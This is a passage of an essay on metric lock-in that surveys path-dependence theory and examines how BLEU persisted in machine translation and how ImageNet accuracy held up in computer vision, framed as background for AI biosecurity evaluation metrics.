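# Precedents of metric lock-in in machine learning and regulatory science, and their lessons for AI biosecurity metrics

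## What it means for a measure to become locked in

Metric lock-in occurs when a field keeps using a standard measure after its users have learned its faults and have a better one available. The idea comes from economics, where writers in the 1980s used it to explain why an industry may keep an old technical standard. It also applies to the scores machine-learning researchers use to rank their systems and the animal tests regulators use to judge chemicals. Possible examples include BLEU scores for machine translation, accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection, exam-style tests of language models, the LD50 test for poisons, the Draize eye test and the two-year cancer test in rodents. Their histories are relevant to a much newer group of measures, the tests AI developers use to report whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

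### Measures and what they stand for

A licensing office uses a driving test to judge how safely an applicant will drive over the coming years. That future safety is the *construct*, the thing one wants to know about. The office could let everybody drive and count the crashes, but this would take years and lead to deaths, so an examiner rides along for forty minutes and counts faults. The fault count is a *measure* (or metric), a procedure that turns behaviour into a number or a category. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for something slow and dangerous to observe. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusions that people draw from it. A clean test is fair evidence that someone can cope with town traffic but poor evidence that they will leave their phone alone on a motorway at night. The licence is a *default*, because employers expect to see it and a van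 driver who offers ten years of dashcam footage instead has to explain why.

Validity in this sense belongs to the conclusion rather than to the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as a formula for machine-learning benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion:

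M(F) ∧ A → I

Three assumptions are enough to conclude that a model will do about as well on new examples of the same kind: the test data are independent of the models, the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Broader conclusions, such as "the field is getting better at recognising images", need further assumptions, and many benchmarks depend heavily on these. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that fewer than 10% of them used complete real-world tasks.

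### Path dependence and increasing returns

The best-known account of how a default holds its place concerns the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can strongly influence its outcome. Christopher Sholes, who designed the machine that Remington later manufactured, rearranged its keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY layout, and rival machines without typebars did not need it. The home row of one competing keyboard, the "Ideal", had ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

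When touch typing arrived, its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned the same layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David names three conditions behind this outcome. The keyboard had to match the layout the typist had learned (technical interrelatedness), the whole system became cheaper for each user as its share grew (economies of scale), and typists could not easily unlearn what they had learned (quasi-irreversible investment). All three have counterparts in measurement. A score is most useful when it can be compared with other people's scores, a common procedure saves everyone work, and years of results in an old unit are expensive to redo.

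The economist Brian Arthur studied the general mechanism, *increasing returns*, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone falls in with it, and a dog running into the road on an early morning may have decided which. Nothing is lost there, since either side would do. But Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows that the winner need not be the efficient choice. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, reproduces the numbers:

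| Previous adoptions | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of technique A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff of technique B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A, which has a payoff of 10, over B, which has a payoff of 4. That choice slightly raises A's payoff for the next adopter and leaves B's at 4, so nobody ever chooses B, although after ninety adoptions its payoff would have been 31, compared with 19 for A.

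Papers on AI evaluation describe a similar pattern. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), new benchmarks often have trouble gaining ground because well-cited ones carry so much authority. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) adds that a few widely shared benchmarks make results easier to compare and therefore steer what researchers work on.

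### The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis

Later work disputes the claim that QWERTY locked typists into an inferior keyboard. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout recovered its cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing records and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. By Puffert's account, they showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, even regards QWERTY and its foreign variants as highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

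Liebowitz and Margolis's theoretical point matters more for measures. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, then learn that another path would have been better. The outcome is regrettable, but the choice was not a mistake. Only the third degree involves an error that someone could have corrected: people knew of a better, feasible alternative and did not take it. Judging whether an alternative was better and feasible includes counting the costs of switching and of getting everyone to agree.

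They doubt that the third degree is common. If adopters knew Arthur's table and expected more than thirty others to follow, they would all pick B. If they did not know it, an owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

Defenders of path dependence have criticised this objection. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, judges the three-way classification to be of limited use at best, and Puffert points out that the interesting cases usually involve people who could not foresee the payoffs. The objection also has an internal difficulty, because if the cost of coordination is treated like any other cost, almost every inferior standard that survives is efficient by definition. The remedy of a far-sighted owner is weak for measures, because hardly anyone owns a scoring formula or earns money by subsidising its first users.

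Nevertheless, Liebowitz and Margolis put the burden of proof in the right place. Neither the age of a measure nor a long list of its faults proves that keeping it is a mistake. Somebody has to point to the better alternative and show that people could afford it. A measure is therefore locked in only if four conditions hold:

1. It is a default. People who leave it out have to justify themselves.
2. Its limits are publicly known. Otherwise its users are simply uninformed.
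3. A usable alternative exists, which supports the intended conclusions better at a price that users can pay, the switch included.
4. Use continues because others use it. If people keep a measure because it is cheap and good enough for their purpose, it has earned its place.

The last condition is the hardest to establish because people have mixed motives. The most direct evidence comes from users who say they report a score only to compare their results with earlier work, or from reviewers and authorities who accept no other measure.

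### A worked example

Suppose a user's benefit from a measure is its validity plus the share of other users who use it. The old measure has a validity of 0.5, the new one has a validity of 0.8, and a share *p* of the other users has already switched.

- Old measure: 0.5 + (1 − *p*)
- New measure: 0.8 + *p*

Switching is better than staying when 0.8 + *p* is greater than 1.5 − *p*, which means *p* must exceed 0.35. Below 35%, every user does better by staying, even though each would get 1.8 instead of 1.5 if everyone switched. A user who switches alone drops from 1.5 to 0.8.

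Liebowitz and Margolis's objection enters this calculation as a switching cost. A cost of 0.1 per user raises the threshold to 40%. If the cost exceeds 0.3, switching is not worthwhile even if everyone does it together, and the old measure should be kept. The result also depends on how much weight users give to comparability. For a user who weights it less than 0.3 times as much as validity, the new measure is better from the first day.

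The numbers are invented, and real users do not compare themselves with a whole field. Easley and Kleinberg (2010) explain in *Cascading Behavior in Networks* that people's choices depend on what others in their network do. The share that matters is the share among the people whose results a user has to match, so a close-knit specialty may switch on its own or keep its old measure long after neighbouring specialties have switched.

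Many users also have the possibility of reporting both measures. Economists who study competing conventions call this the "bilingual option", a term that *Unstable diffusion in social networks* (2021) uses for joining two rival activities at once. Someone who reports both has the better evidence and remains comparable with everybody, at the extra cost *c* of running a second measure:

- Both measures: 0.8 + 1 − *c*

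If *c* is below 0.3, reporting both measures beats reporting only the old one, even when nobody else uses the new one. The 35% threshold therefore disappears, and a single user can begin. Once everyone reports both, each user can drop the old measure, keep a payoff of 1.8 and save *c*.

Earlier results remain in the old measure even after users switch to the new one. If a fifth of the results that a user needs for comparison exist only in the old measure, reporting the new one alone yields 1.6, and reporting both remains worthwhile while *c* is below 0.2, so an old measure can survive for a long time in the second column of a table. The size of *c* also depends on the measure. It is close to zero for a score that a computer works out in seconds, but for a second test that takes laboratory animals and months of work, *c* may well exceed the gain in validity, and then nobody starts running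 the test.

Supporting both an established standard and a new one does not always help the new one. When makers of rival typewriters added QWERTY models to their range, typists stayed with QWERTY because switching would have meant relearning how to type.

### Goodhart's law and saturation

Two other troubles of measurement are easy to confuse with lock-in. Goodhart's law goes back to a 1975 remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart on monetary policy. Its popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, through Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define the effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four ways in which it happens:

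- Selecting for a high score also selects for luck and error (regressional).
- Extreme scores occur under conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds (extremal).
- Someone intervenes on the score, or on a link between score and goal, and breaks the connection (causal).
- People with aims of their own exploit the measure (adversarial).

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large.

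Goodhart's law thus concerns the link between a measure and its construct, while lock-in concerns the choice of measure. If driving instructors drill their pupils on the examiners' favourite routes, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safe driving, which is a Goodhart effect. If the licensing office then keeps the test because every insurer and employer relies on it, the test is locked in. Either can occur without the other, but together they are worse. If optimisation lowered the validity of the old measure in the worked example from 0.5 to 0.3, the threshold for switching would fall only from 35% to 25%. Even at a validity of zero, users would lose by switching until 10% had already done so.

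A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so alike that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the top models, besides being statistically indistinguishable, score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If they are indistinguishable but not near that level, the paper calls this stagnation. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A gap as large as its standard error gives 0.37, and a gap a third that size gives 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed saturation.

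A measure can become locked in without being saturated, and a saturated benchmark may have been perfectly valid. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers consider the problem essentially solved. Saturation weakens a benchmark's position as the default, because authors have little to report when its scores no longer distinguish between systems.

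### Removal, demotion and change of task

A default can lose its position (*displacement*) in three ways. In a removal, people stop using the measure, usually because an authority deletes it from its rules or a field agrees to drop it. In a demotion, people still report the measure but base decisions on something else. The bilingual option tends to lead to demotion. In a change of task, people no longer need to know what the measure was used to find out. If cars drove themselves, for example, licensing offices would stop testing drivers, even if no one had settled whether the test was any good. A change of task is therefore poor evidence that criticism works, even if the old measure disappears completely.

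### A harm that nobody can observe

AI biosecurity metrics are meant to measure whether people who intend harm would get further with a model than without it. No experimenter can let that happen and count the results, so every available test is a proxy. In other fields, people can eventually identify a poor proxy by comparing it with real outcomes, as when a driver licensing office checks its test results against crash records after a few years. Developers who test a model's knowledge of biology have no such records.

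This changes the calculation in the worked example, where users knew that one measure had a validity of 0.5 and the other 0.8. In biosecurity both figures are guesses, but anyone can look up which tests other developers report. Developers choosing a test will therefore tend to give more weight to what others use than to validity. Puffert notes that David warned of this in general terms in the 1980s, saying that lock-in may come too quickly, before anyone knows how beneficial the different paths would have been.

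## BLEU scores in machine translation

Anyone who reads both languages can see the errors in a machine translation, but having bilingual readers check translations is expensive and slow. A developer who changes a system every day cannot wait weeks for their verdict. In 2002, researchers at IBM therefore proposed BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), a score that a computer calculates in seconds by comparing a system's output with a reference translation that a professional has already written. BLEU became the field's default metric, and most papers on machine translation still reported it in 2025, although researchers have been publishing its faults since 2006.

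### How BLEU works

BLEU measures the overlap in n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, between a machine translation and a reference translation. For each *n* from one to four, the precision pₙ is the fraction of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. Under a rule called clipping, each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output that consisted only of "the" repeated nine times would have perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains "the".

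A system could still get a high precision by producing only a few safe words, so a brevity penalty lowers the score of short outputs. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty BP is 1 when *c* is at least *r*, and exp(1 − r/c) when it is smaller. BLEU is this penalty multiplied by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The score runs from 0 to 1, although most authors multiply it by 100 and speak of BLEU points.

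Suppose the reference for a line in a medicine leaflet is "the patient should not take the tablet with food". One system leaves out a single word, and another produces a correct paraphrase:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should take the tablet with food | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| the tablet must not be taken by the patient at mealtimes | 5/11 | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 1 | 0 |

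The output with the high score reverses the instruction. The correct output scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Many programs smooth the score by replacing a zero count with a small positive number, but the incorrect output still scores higher.

BLEU is harsh on a single sentence, but IBM's researchers designed it for whole test sets. The program adds up the matches over all the sentences, often about a thousand, before it calculates the score. It also accepts several reference translations of the same sentence, which gives a paraphrase a better chance of matching. People who use BLEU are betting that chance mismatches in wording even out over a thousand sentences, so that the better system still gets the higher score.

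### Agreement with human readers

Most of the evidence on that bet comes from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Teams submit systems that translate the same texts, and people rate the results. In the WMT metrics task, other researchers score the same outputs automatically, and the organisers compute how closely each metric agrees with the people. They measure agreement on which system is better (the system level) and on which translation of a sentence or paragraph is better (the segment level). The human rating method has changed over time. From 2017, annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100. In a later procedure, they mark individual errors, and the translation usually loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

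In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn suggested that BLEU was biased against certain technologies and correlated best with human judgments when the systems being compared worked in similar ways. Reiter (2018) recounts this in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* but could not settle the point, because many papers do not name the technologies they compare. The review covers 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. It treats BLEU like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, as when researchers judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood instead of by how long patients live. Using thresholds from the assessment of medical treatments, it classes a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, one between 0.70 and 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low.

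In the studies Reiter reviewed, BLEU's correlations with human evaluations were mostly medium or high only for whole translation systems. They were poor for individual texts and for programs that generate text without translating. The correlations also varied widely under nearly identical conditions. For English–German news translation at WMT, the correlation was −0.43 in 2009, 0.22 in 2012 and 0.83 in 2013, and a developer with a new system cannot know which of these to expect. None of the studies involved real users, and the one paper that compared systems' BLEU scores with people's performance on a task found only low or negative correlations. Reiter concludes that BLEU suits its inventors' purpose, to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" during development, but that authors should not use it as their main evidence.

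Two years later, Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn found that even good correlations could mislead. If one or two systems in a group are far worse than the rest, any metric will score them lower, which alone raises the correlation. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that without such outliers, some metrics correlated negatively with human judgement. Mathur's team also looked at pairs of systems three to five BLEU points apart, a gap most authors would consider large. In a quarter of these pairs, human raters either saw no significant difference or preferred the system with the lower BLEU score.

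### chrF and COMET

Better metrics were available by then. Maja Popović published chrF in 2015, which applies BLEU's idea to characters instead of words. It compares runs of up to six characters and measures both how much of the output matches the reference and how much of the reference the output covers. "Taken" gets partial credit when the reference has "take", which helps in languages with many word endings, and the score doesn't depend on how the text is split into words. chrF takes as little compute as BLEU and works in any language. It would still rank the two leaflet sentences in the wrong order, because it also rewards similarity to the reference.

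COMET, which appeared in 2020, predicts the rating that a human would give. Its starting point is a language model that has already learned from text in about a hundred languages, and it works in four steps:

1. The model turns the source sentence, the system's output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. A small additional network combines these numbers into a single predicted rating.
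3. During training, the program compares the prediction with the rating that people gave the same translation in an earlier WMT task, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
4. To score a whole system, the program averages the predictions for all its translations.

Human raters mark down a translation that omits a "not" and accept a good paraphrase, so COMET can learn to do both from its training data. A reference-free version scores the output against the source alone.

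Learned metrics such as COMET also have gaps. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMET a file of empty lines in place of a German translation. The file scored 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real system, although BLEU would have given it zero. When they replaced a Russian translation with a Ukrainian one, the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797, while random sentences in correct Russian scored 0.463. An outdated version of the software gave a set of Chinese translations 0.911, compared with 0.862 from the current version. Skewing the training data by removing the lowest quarter of the English–German human ratings raised COMET's score for the same German translations from 0.770 to 0.790. Zouhar and colleagues advise users to run BLEU or chrF as well, to catch empty or wrong-language output. This is a good reason to keep a string-based metric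 as a backup, but it supports chrF as much as BLEU.

### Choosing between two systems

Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft tested metrics on the decision that developers face, which is whether a new system is better than another. Their 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems gave them 3,344 pairs of systems to compare. A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs for which it ranks the two systems in the same order as the human raters, so random guessing would give about 50%. COMET reached 83.4%, chrF 75.6% and BLEU 74.6%.

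Many of these pairs were close calls on which human raters might disagree too. Among the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant human preference, COMET was right on 96.5%, chrF on 89.5% and BLEU on 88.2%. BLEU reversed the human verdict in the other 203 pairs. The median gap in those pairs was 1.3 BLEU points, and researchers have long regarded a gap of one or two points as reliable.

Microsoft may have rejected some good systems because of such mistakes. Its developers normally sent a new version to human raters only if it had improved on BLEU. Among 161 pairs of Microsoft's own successive systems, BLEU agreed with the raters in 99.4% of cases and COMET in 98.1%. Among 246 pairs that compared a Microsoft system with another company's, where BLEU had not influenced the selection, BLEU agreed with the raters in 90.7% of cases and COMET in 98.4%. BLEU probably did better on Microsoft's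 own pairs because versions with lower BLEU scores never reached the raters, which left few cases where BLEU could be wrong. Kocmi and colleagues infer that Microsoft had rejected systems people would have preferred. They call this evidence indirect, since nobody rated the rejected versions and the remaining pairs may have been easy for every metric.

A year later, the organisers of the metrics task, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), published *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, with a subtitle that begins "Stop Using BLEU". The paper compared metrics with expert ratings of translated news, social media, e-commerce and chat texts in three language pairs. The trained metrics agreed better with the experts and remained reliable across all four kinds of text, while BLEU and chrF correlated poorly with the expert ratings.

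### How many papers used BLEU

This criticism had little effect on what authors reported. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers that compared at least two translation systems and had appeared at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these papers, 98.8% reported BLEU scores. In 74.3%, BLEU was the only metric and there was no human evaluation, and this share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics and showed that they agreed better with human judgments. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the same conferences. Only chrF and one other metric were used in more than two papers.

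Researchers came to depend more on BLEU even as the case against it grew stronger. Earlier in the decade, they had more often reported a second metric alongside BLEU, and in 2011 as many as 65% of papers tested whether differences in scores were statistically significant. Such tests became much rarer after 2016.

Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) extended the count in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*. Of 345 translation papers at two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023, 341 used BLEU, again 98.8%. COMET appeared in 36 papers (10.4%) and chrF in 30. COMET was available to download for most of that period.

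*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) provides the first clear sign of change. It used several language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers and analysed 3,334 of them that dealt with generating text, about a quarter of which concerned translation. The share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, while the share using COMET reached 39.0%.

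Yang and colleagues' count starts about ten percentage points below the other two, probably because it also includes papers in which translation is one task among several. The earlier counts searched titles for words such as "translation". Over the whole six years, BLEU's share was 81.5% for all translation papers and 87.4% for those that dealt only with translation. The level therefore depends on which papers one counts, but a fall of nearly 27 points within a single count is too large to dismiss.

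### The 2025 metrics task

Just as authors began to leave BLEU, the WMT task produced its best results for the metric in years. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of automatic raters with people in 14 language pairs that had reference translations. They measured how often a rater and the people ranked two systems the same way, with an adjustment for how certain each ranking was, and how often they ranked two translations of the same passage the same way. The overall figure is the average of the two:

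| Rater | Overall | System level | Segment level | System level, without metric-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref (prompts OpenAI's o3) | 0.698 | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.672 | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.669 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
| BLEU | 0.657 | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.593 | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.834 |

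BLEU beat COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, and chrF beat both. The organisers call the strength of the older metrics surprising and suggest several causes. They had deliberately picked source texts that are hard to translate. The passages were closer to paragraphs than to sentences, so each language pair had fewer of them. The task also included more languages than in the past, and translation quality varied accordingly. COMET-22 was trained on ratings from 2017 to 2019, which means that much of this material may have been unlike anything in its training data.

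The organisers also checked whether their scoring method had caused the result. They had computed the system-level figures from averages of segment scores, which is not how BLEU normally works. When they instead counted correctly ranked pairs, which requires no such averaging, BLEU scored 0.767 and COMET-22 scored 0.701, almost the same as before.

Cavalin and colleagues attribute much of BLEU's bad reputation to the usual way of adding up matches across sentences. Suppose a 30-word output has 15 matching words and a 10-word output has 9. Adding up first gives 24/40, or 0.60, while averaging the two sentences' scores gives 0.70, because the long sentence no longer counts three times as much as the short one. On WMT 2023 data, the correlation with expert ratings was 0.425 for the usual BLEU and 0.776 for the sentence average, still below COMET's 0.923. In 2025, BLEU did about equally well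 either way, so the method of averaging cannot account for all of its failures.

Some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, most likely COMET and its relatives. When Lavie and colleagues excluded these systems, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU. BLEU's figure hardly changed, presumably because few developers still tune their systems to it. Over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, therefore accounts for all of COMET-22's system-level deficit against BLEU, but it does not explain why COMET lost the large lead it had in 2021.

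BLEU's good result also depended on good references. Human raters ranked the professional reference above every system in some language pairs and in the middle in others. BLEU's agreement with the raters was 0.151 lower in the second group, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower.

### Language models as judges

The highest system-level scores in 2025 came from large language models that had not been trained to evaluate translations. The organisers gave 12 general-purpose models a standard prompt asking them to rate each translation, without examples or a reference translation. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 ranked systems more reliably than any traditional metric, but small models did poorly, and Mistral 7B scored only 0.527. At the segment level, even the best of the 12 scored below BLEU. These results favour using a large language model to compare two systems, but chrF to compare two versions of a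 paragraph.

Language models are also better at detecting severe translation failures. Some systems that were supposed to write Serbian in Cyrillic used Latin script instead, and raters gave this output almost no points. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric detected these failures, using a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A second human annotator scored 86%, Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%.

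Translation researchers have been slow to use language models as judges. Yang and colleagues found almost none in translation papers before 2025, although 46% of all text-generation papers that year used them. Across all years, only 37% of the papers that used these judges compared their ratings with human ones. In those papers, agreement was fairly good for overall quality but much weaker for specific qualities such as fluency, where the median correlation was about 0.4 or less. Researchers who switch to language-model judges without checking them against human ratings would repeat the mistake that critics found in the use of BLEU.

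### Languages with little data

A trained metric needs text in the target language, and preferably human ratings of translations into it. Cavalin and colleagues point out that trained metrics cover only the hundred or so languages with the most data, while almost 7,000 others lack enough text even to train a translation system. For those languages, string overlap may be the only automatic option. A trained metric can also learn that most earlier translations into a language were bad, and so give a good one a low score.

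The 2025 results support this concern only in part. In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, BLEU detected disastrous translations somewhat better than COMET-22 (39% against 30%), but both were far below the second human annotator's 78%. In Serbian, COMET-22 did better than BLEU. String metrics also require a reference translation, which is often missing for small languages. The organisers had none for Maasai when they began their evaluation, so they could not calculate BLEU.

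Low-resource languages are thus a good reason to keep a string-based metric, but not to keep BLEU in particular, because chrF needs nothing beyond what BLEU needs. They also do not explain the counts above. Marie and colleagues remark that translation papers deal almost exclusively with translation from or into English and repeatedly use the same language pairs.

### Why authors stayed with BLEU

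Marie and colleagues suggest that authors used BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones and found differences in BLEU easier to interpret than differences in an unfamiliar score. Reviewers added pressure. One conference reviewer in 2017 was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric, METEOR, but not BLEU. Nobody surveyed the authors, so these motives are conjecture. The wish to compare results is consistent with the fact that nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from other papers, a practice that was rare before 2015.

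BLEU scores from different papers were often less comparable than they seemed. BLEU depends on how a program splits the text into words and treats capitals and punctuation, and many papers do not report these settings. By changing them, Marie and colleagues moved the score of one unchanged set of Japanese–English translations from 25.5 to 27.8, a larger gain than many papers claim for a new method. Researchers who were used to BLEU could also misjudge how much a difference in scores meant. Many treat half a point as meaningful, but Lavie and colleagues estimate that a difference must reach 0.87 points for 80% confidence that it is statistically significant, and 3.0 points for 80% confidence that human raters would see a significant difference in the same direction. They publish equivalent thresholds for other metrics, such as 0.017 for COMET-22, to help authors interpret the newer scores.

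In *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?*, Reiter (2020) suspects that researchers keep using BLEU mainly because they want a scoring function for a contest. Players in a contest take the rules as given, and those who have spent years learning to win under them resist a change. On this view, BLEU prevailed because it was the first plausible metric, which makes it a case of path dependence. Reiter rejects the explanation that researchers use BLEU because it has more evidence behind it than any rival. They also use it where the evidence is against it, and summarisation researchers still use a similar metric, ROUGE, which has much weaker support.

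The two explanations overlap, since a contest needs comparable scores, but they predict different behavior when a second metric takes no extra effort. If comparability were the main concern, authors could have reported BLEU for continuity and chrF for validity. A free tool called SacreBLEU calculates both, so the extra effort of a second measure, which mattered in the payoff example, was practically zero. Yet most authors reported BLEU alone, and more of them did so over time. Comparability explains why authors kept reporting BLEU, but not why they so rarely added another metric. Reiter's contest explanation accounts for this better, because a second score adds nothing to a win and may contradict it.

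The rise of COMET has shown that the field can adopt a new metric for an established task, although Reiter had also wondered whether this was almost impossible. But COMET is still a single number that researchers can use to claim that their system beats others, and developers already tune their systems to raise it. Researchers may have changed the metric while continuing to compete for the highest score.

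### Locked in, then demoted

BLEU was a default with publicly known limits, and the reviewers' demands and copied scores show that people used it partly because others did. Whether a better, practical alternative existed depends on the period. Before 2020 the obvious candidate was chrF, which required no extra resources. Kocmi and colleagues found no year of WMT results in which BLEU correlated better than chrF with human judgement. But chrF's advantage in their data was one percentage point, so researchers who stayed with BLEU lost little. Their more serious mistake was to rely on BLEU alone, without significance tests or human readers.

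After 2020, researchers had good reason to switch from BLEU to COMET. COMET was almost nine points more accurate on Microsoft's pairs, it was free, and it covered the languages that most papers studied. Yet only one translation paper in ten used it between 2020 and 2023. This is the clearest period of lock-in, and it was fairly short, since COMET's share had reached 39% by 2025.

BLEU has since been demoted, but only partly. Yang and colleagues now recommend COMET or a similar trained metric as the main measure of translation quality, with BLEU only for comparison with earlier work. By their figures, 61.8% of translation papers in 2025 used BLEU and 39.0% used COMET, so at least 22.8% used BLEU without COMET. Nobody has the authority to forbid this, so the organisers of the metrics task could only ask authors to stop using BLEU. Three years later, most translation papers still reported it.

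## ImageNet accuracy in computer vision

ImageNet accuracy is the percentage of photographs in a fixed collection that a program assigns to the right category. It became the main score in computer vision in 2012, and researchers who build image classifiers still reported it in 2026. Critics built a second test from scratch and found that the scores were unreliable but the ranking of models mostly held. This gave ImageNet a better defence than BLEU had.

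### The dataset and the contest

ImageNet began as a database of photographs sorted under nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Its creators searched Flickr and other websites for each noun, and about 49,000 crowd workers from 167 countries checked whether the pictures showed it. The database grew to about 32,000 categories, but the benchmark uses only 1,000 of them, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter, says the reasons for this selection are not entirely clear. The 1,000 categories include 118 breeds of dog and three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

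A classifier gives every image a score for each class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes, which is a fairer measure when a photograph shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard but has only one label.

An annual contest on these images ran from 2010 to 2017. AlexNet, a neural network that University of Toronto researchers trained on graphics processors, won in 2012 with a top-5 accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 73.8% for the runner-up. Most of the field switched to neural networks, and an ImageNet score became the normal way to show that a new network was better. The best contest entries reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014.

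The organisers kept the labels of the contest's test images secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images instead. The validation labels are public, and developers can check their models against them as often as they like.

### A second test set

After years of such checking, models might have scored well because they had been tuned to those 50,000 images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure with new photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took candidate images uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and showed them to crowd workers in grids of 48, with some original images mixed in. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. For each class, they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals,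 which produced the 10,000-image dataset ImageNetV2.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order hardly changed. The top model slipped to third place, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope is above 1, meaning that models gained slightly more than one point on the new test for each point gained on the old one. If developers had merely fitted their models to the old images, later models would have gained less on the new images, and the slope would be below 1.

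How the researchers picked images greatly affected the scores. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched images but 2.1 points higher on a set of the ten most frequently selected images in each class. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, yet the 14-point difference between them is as large as the whole spread among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

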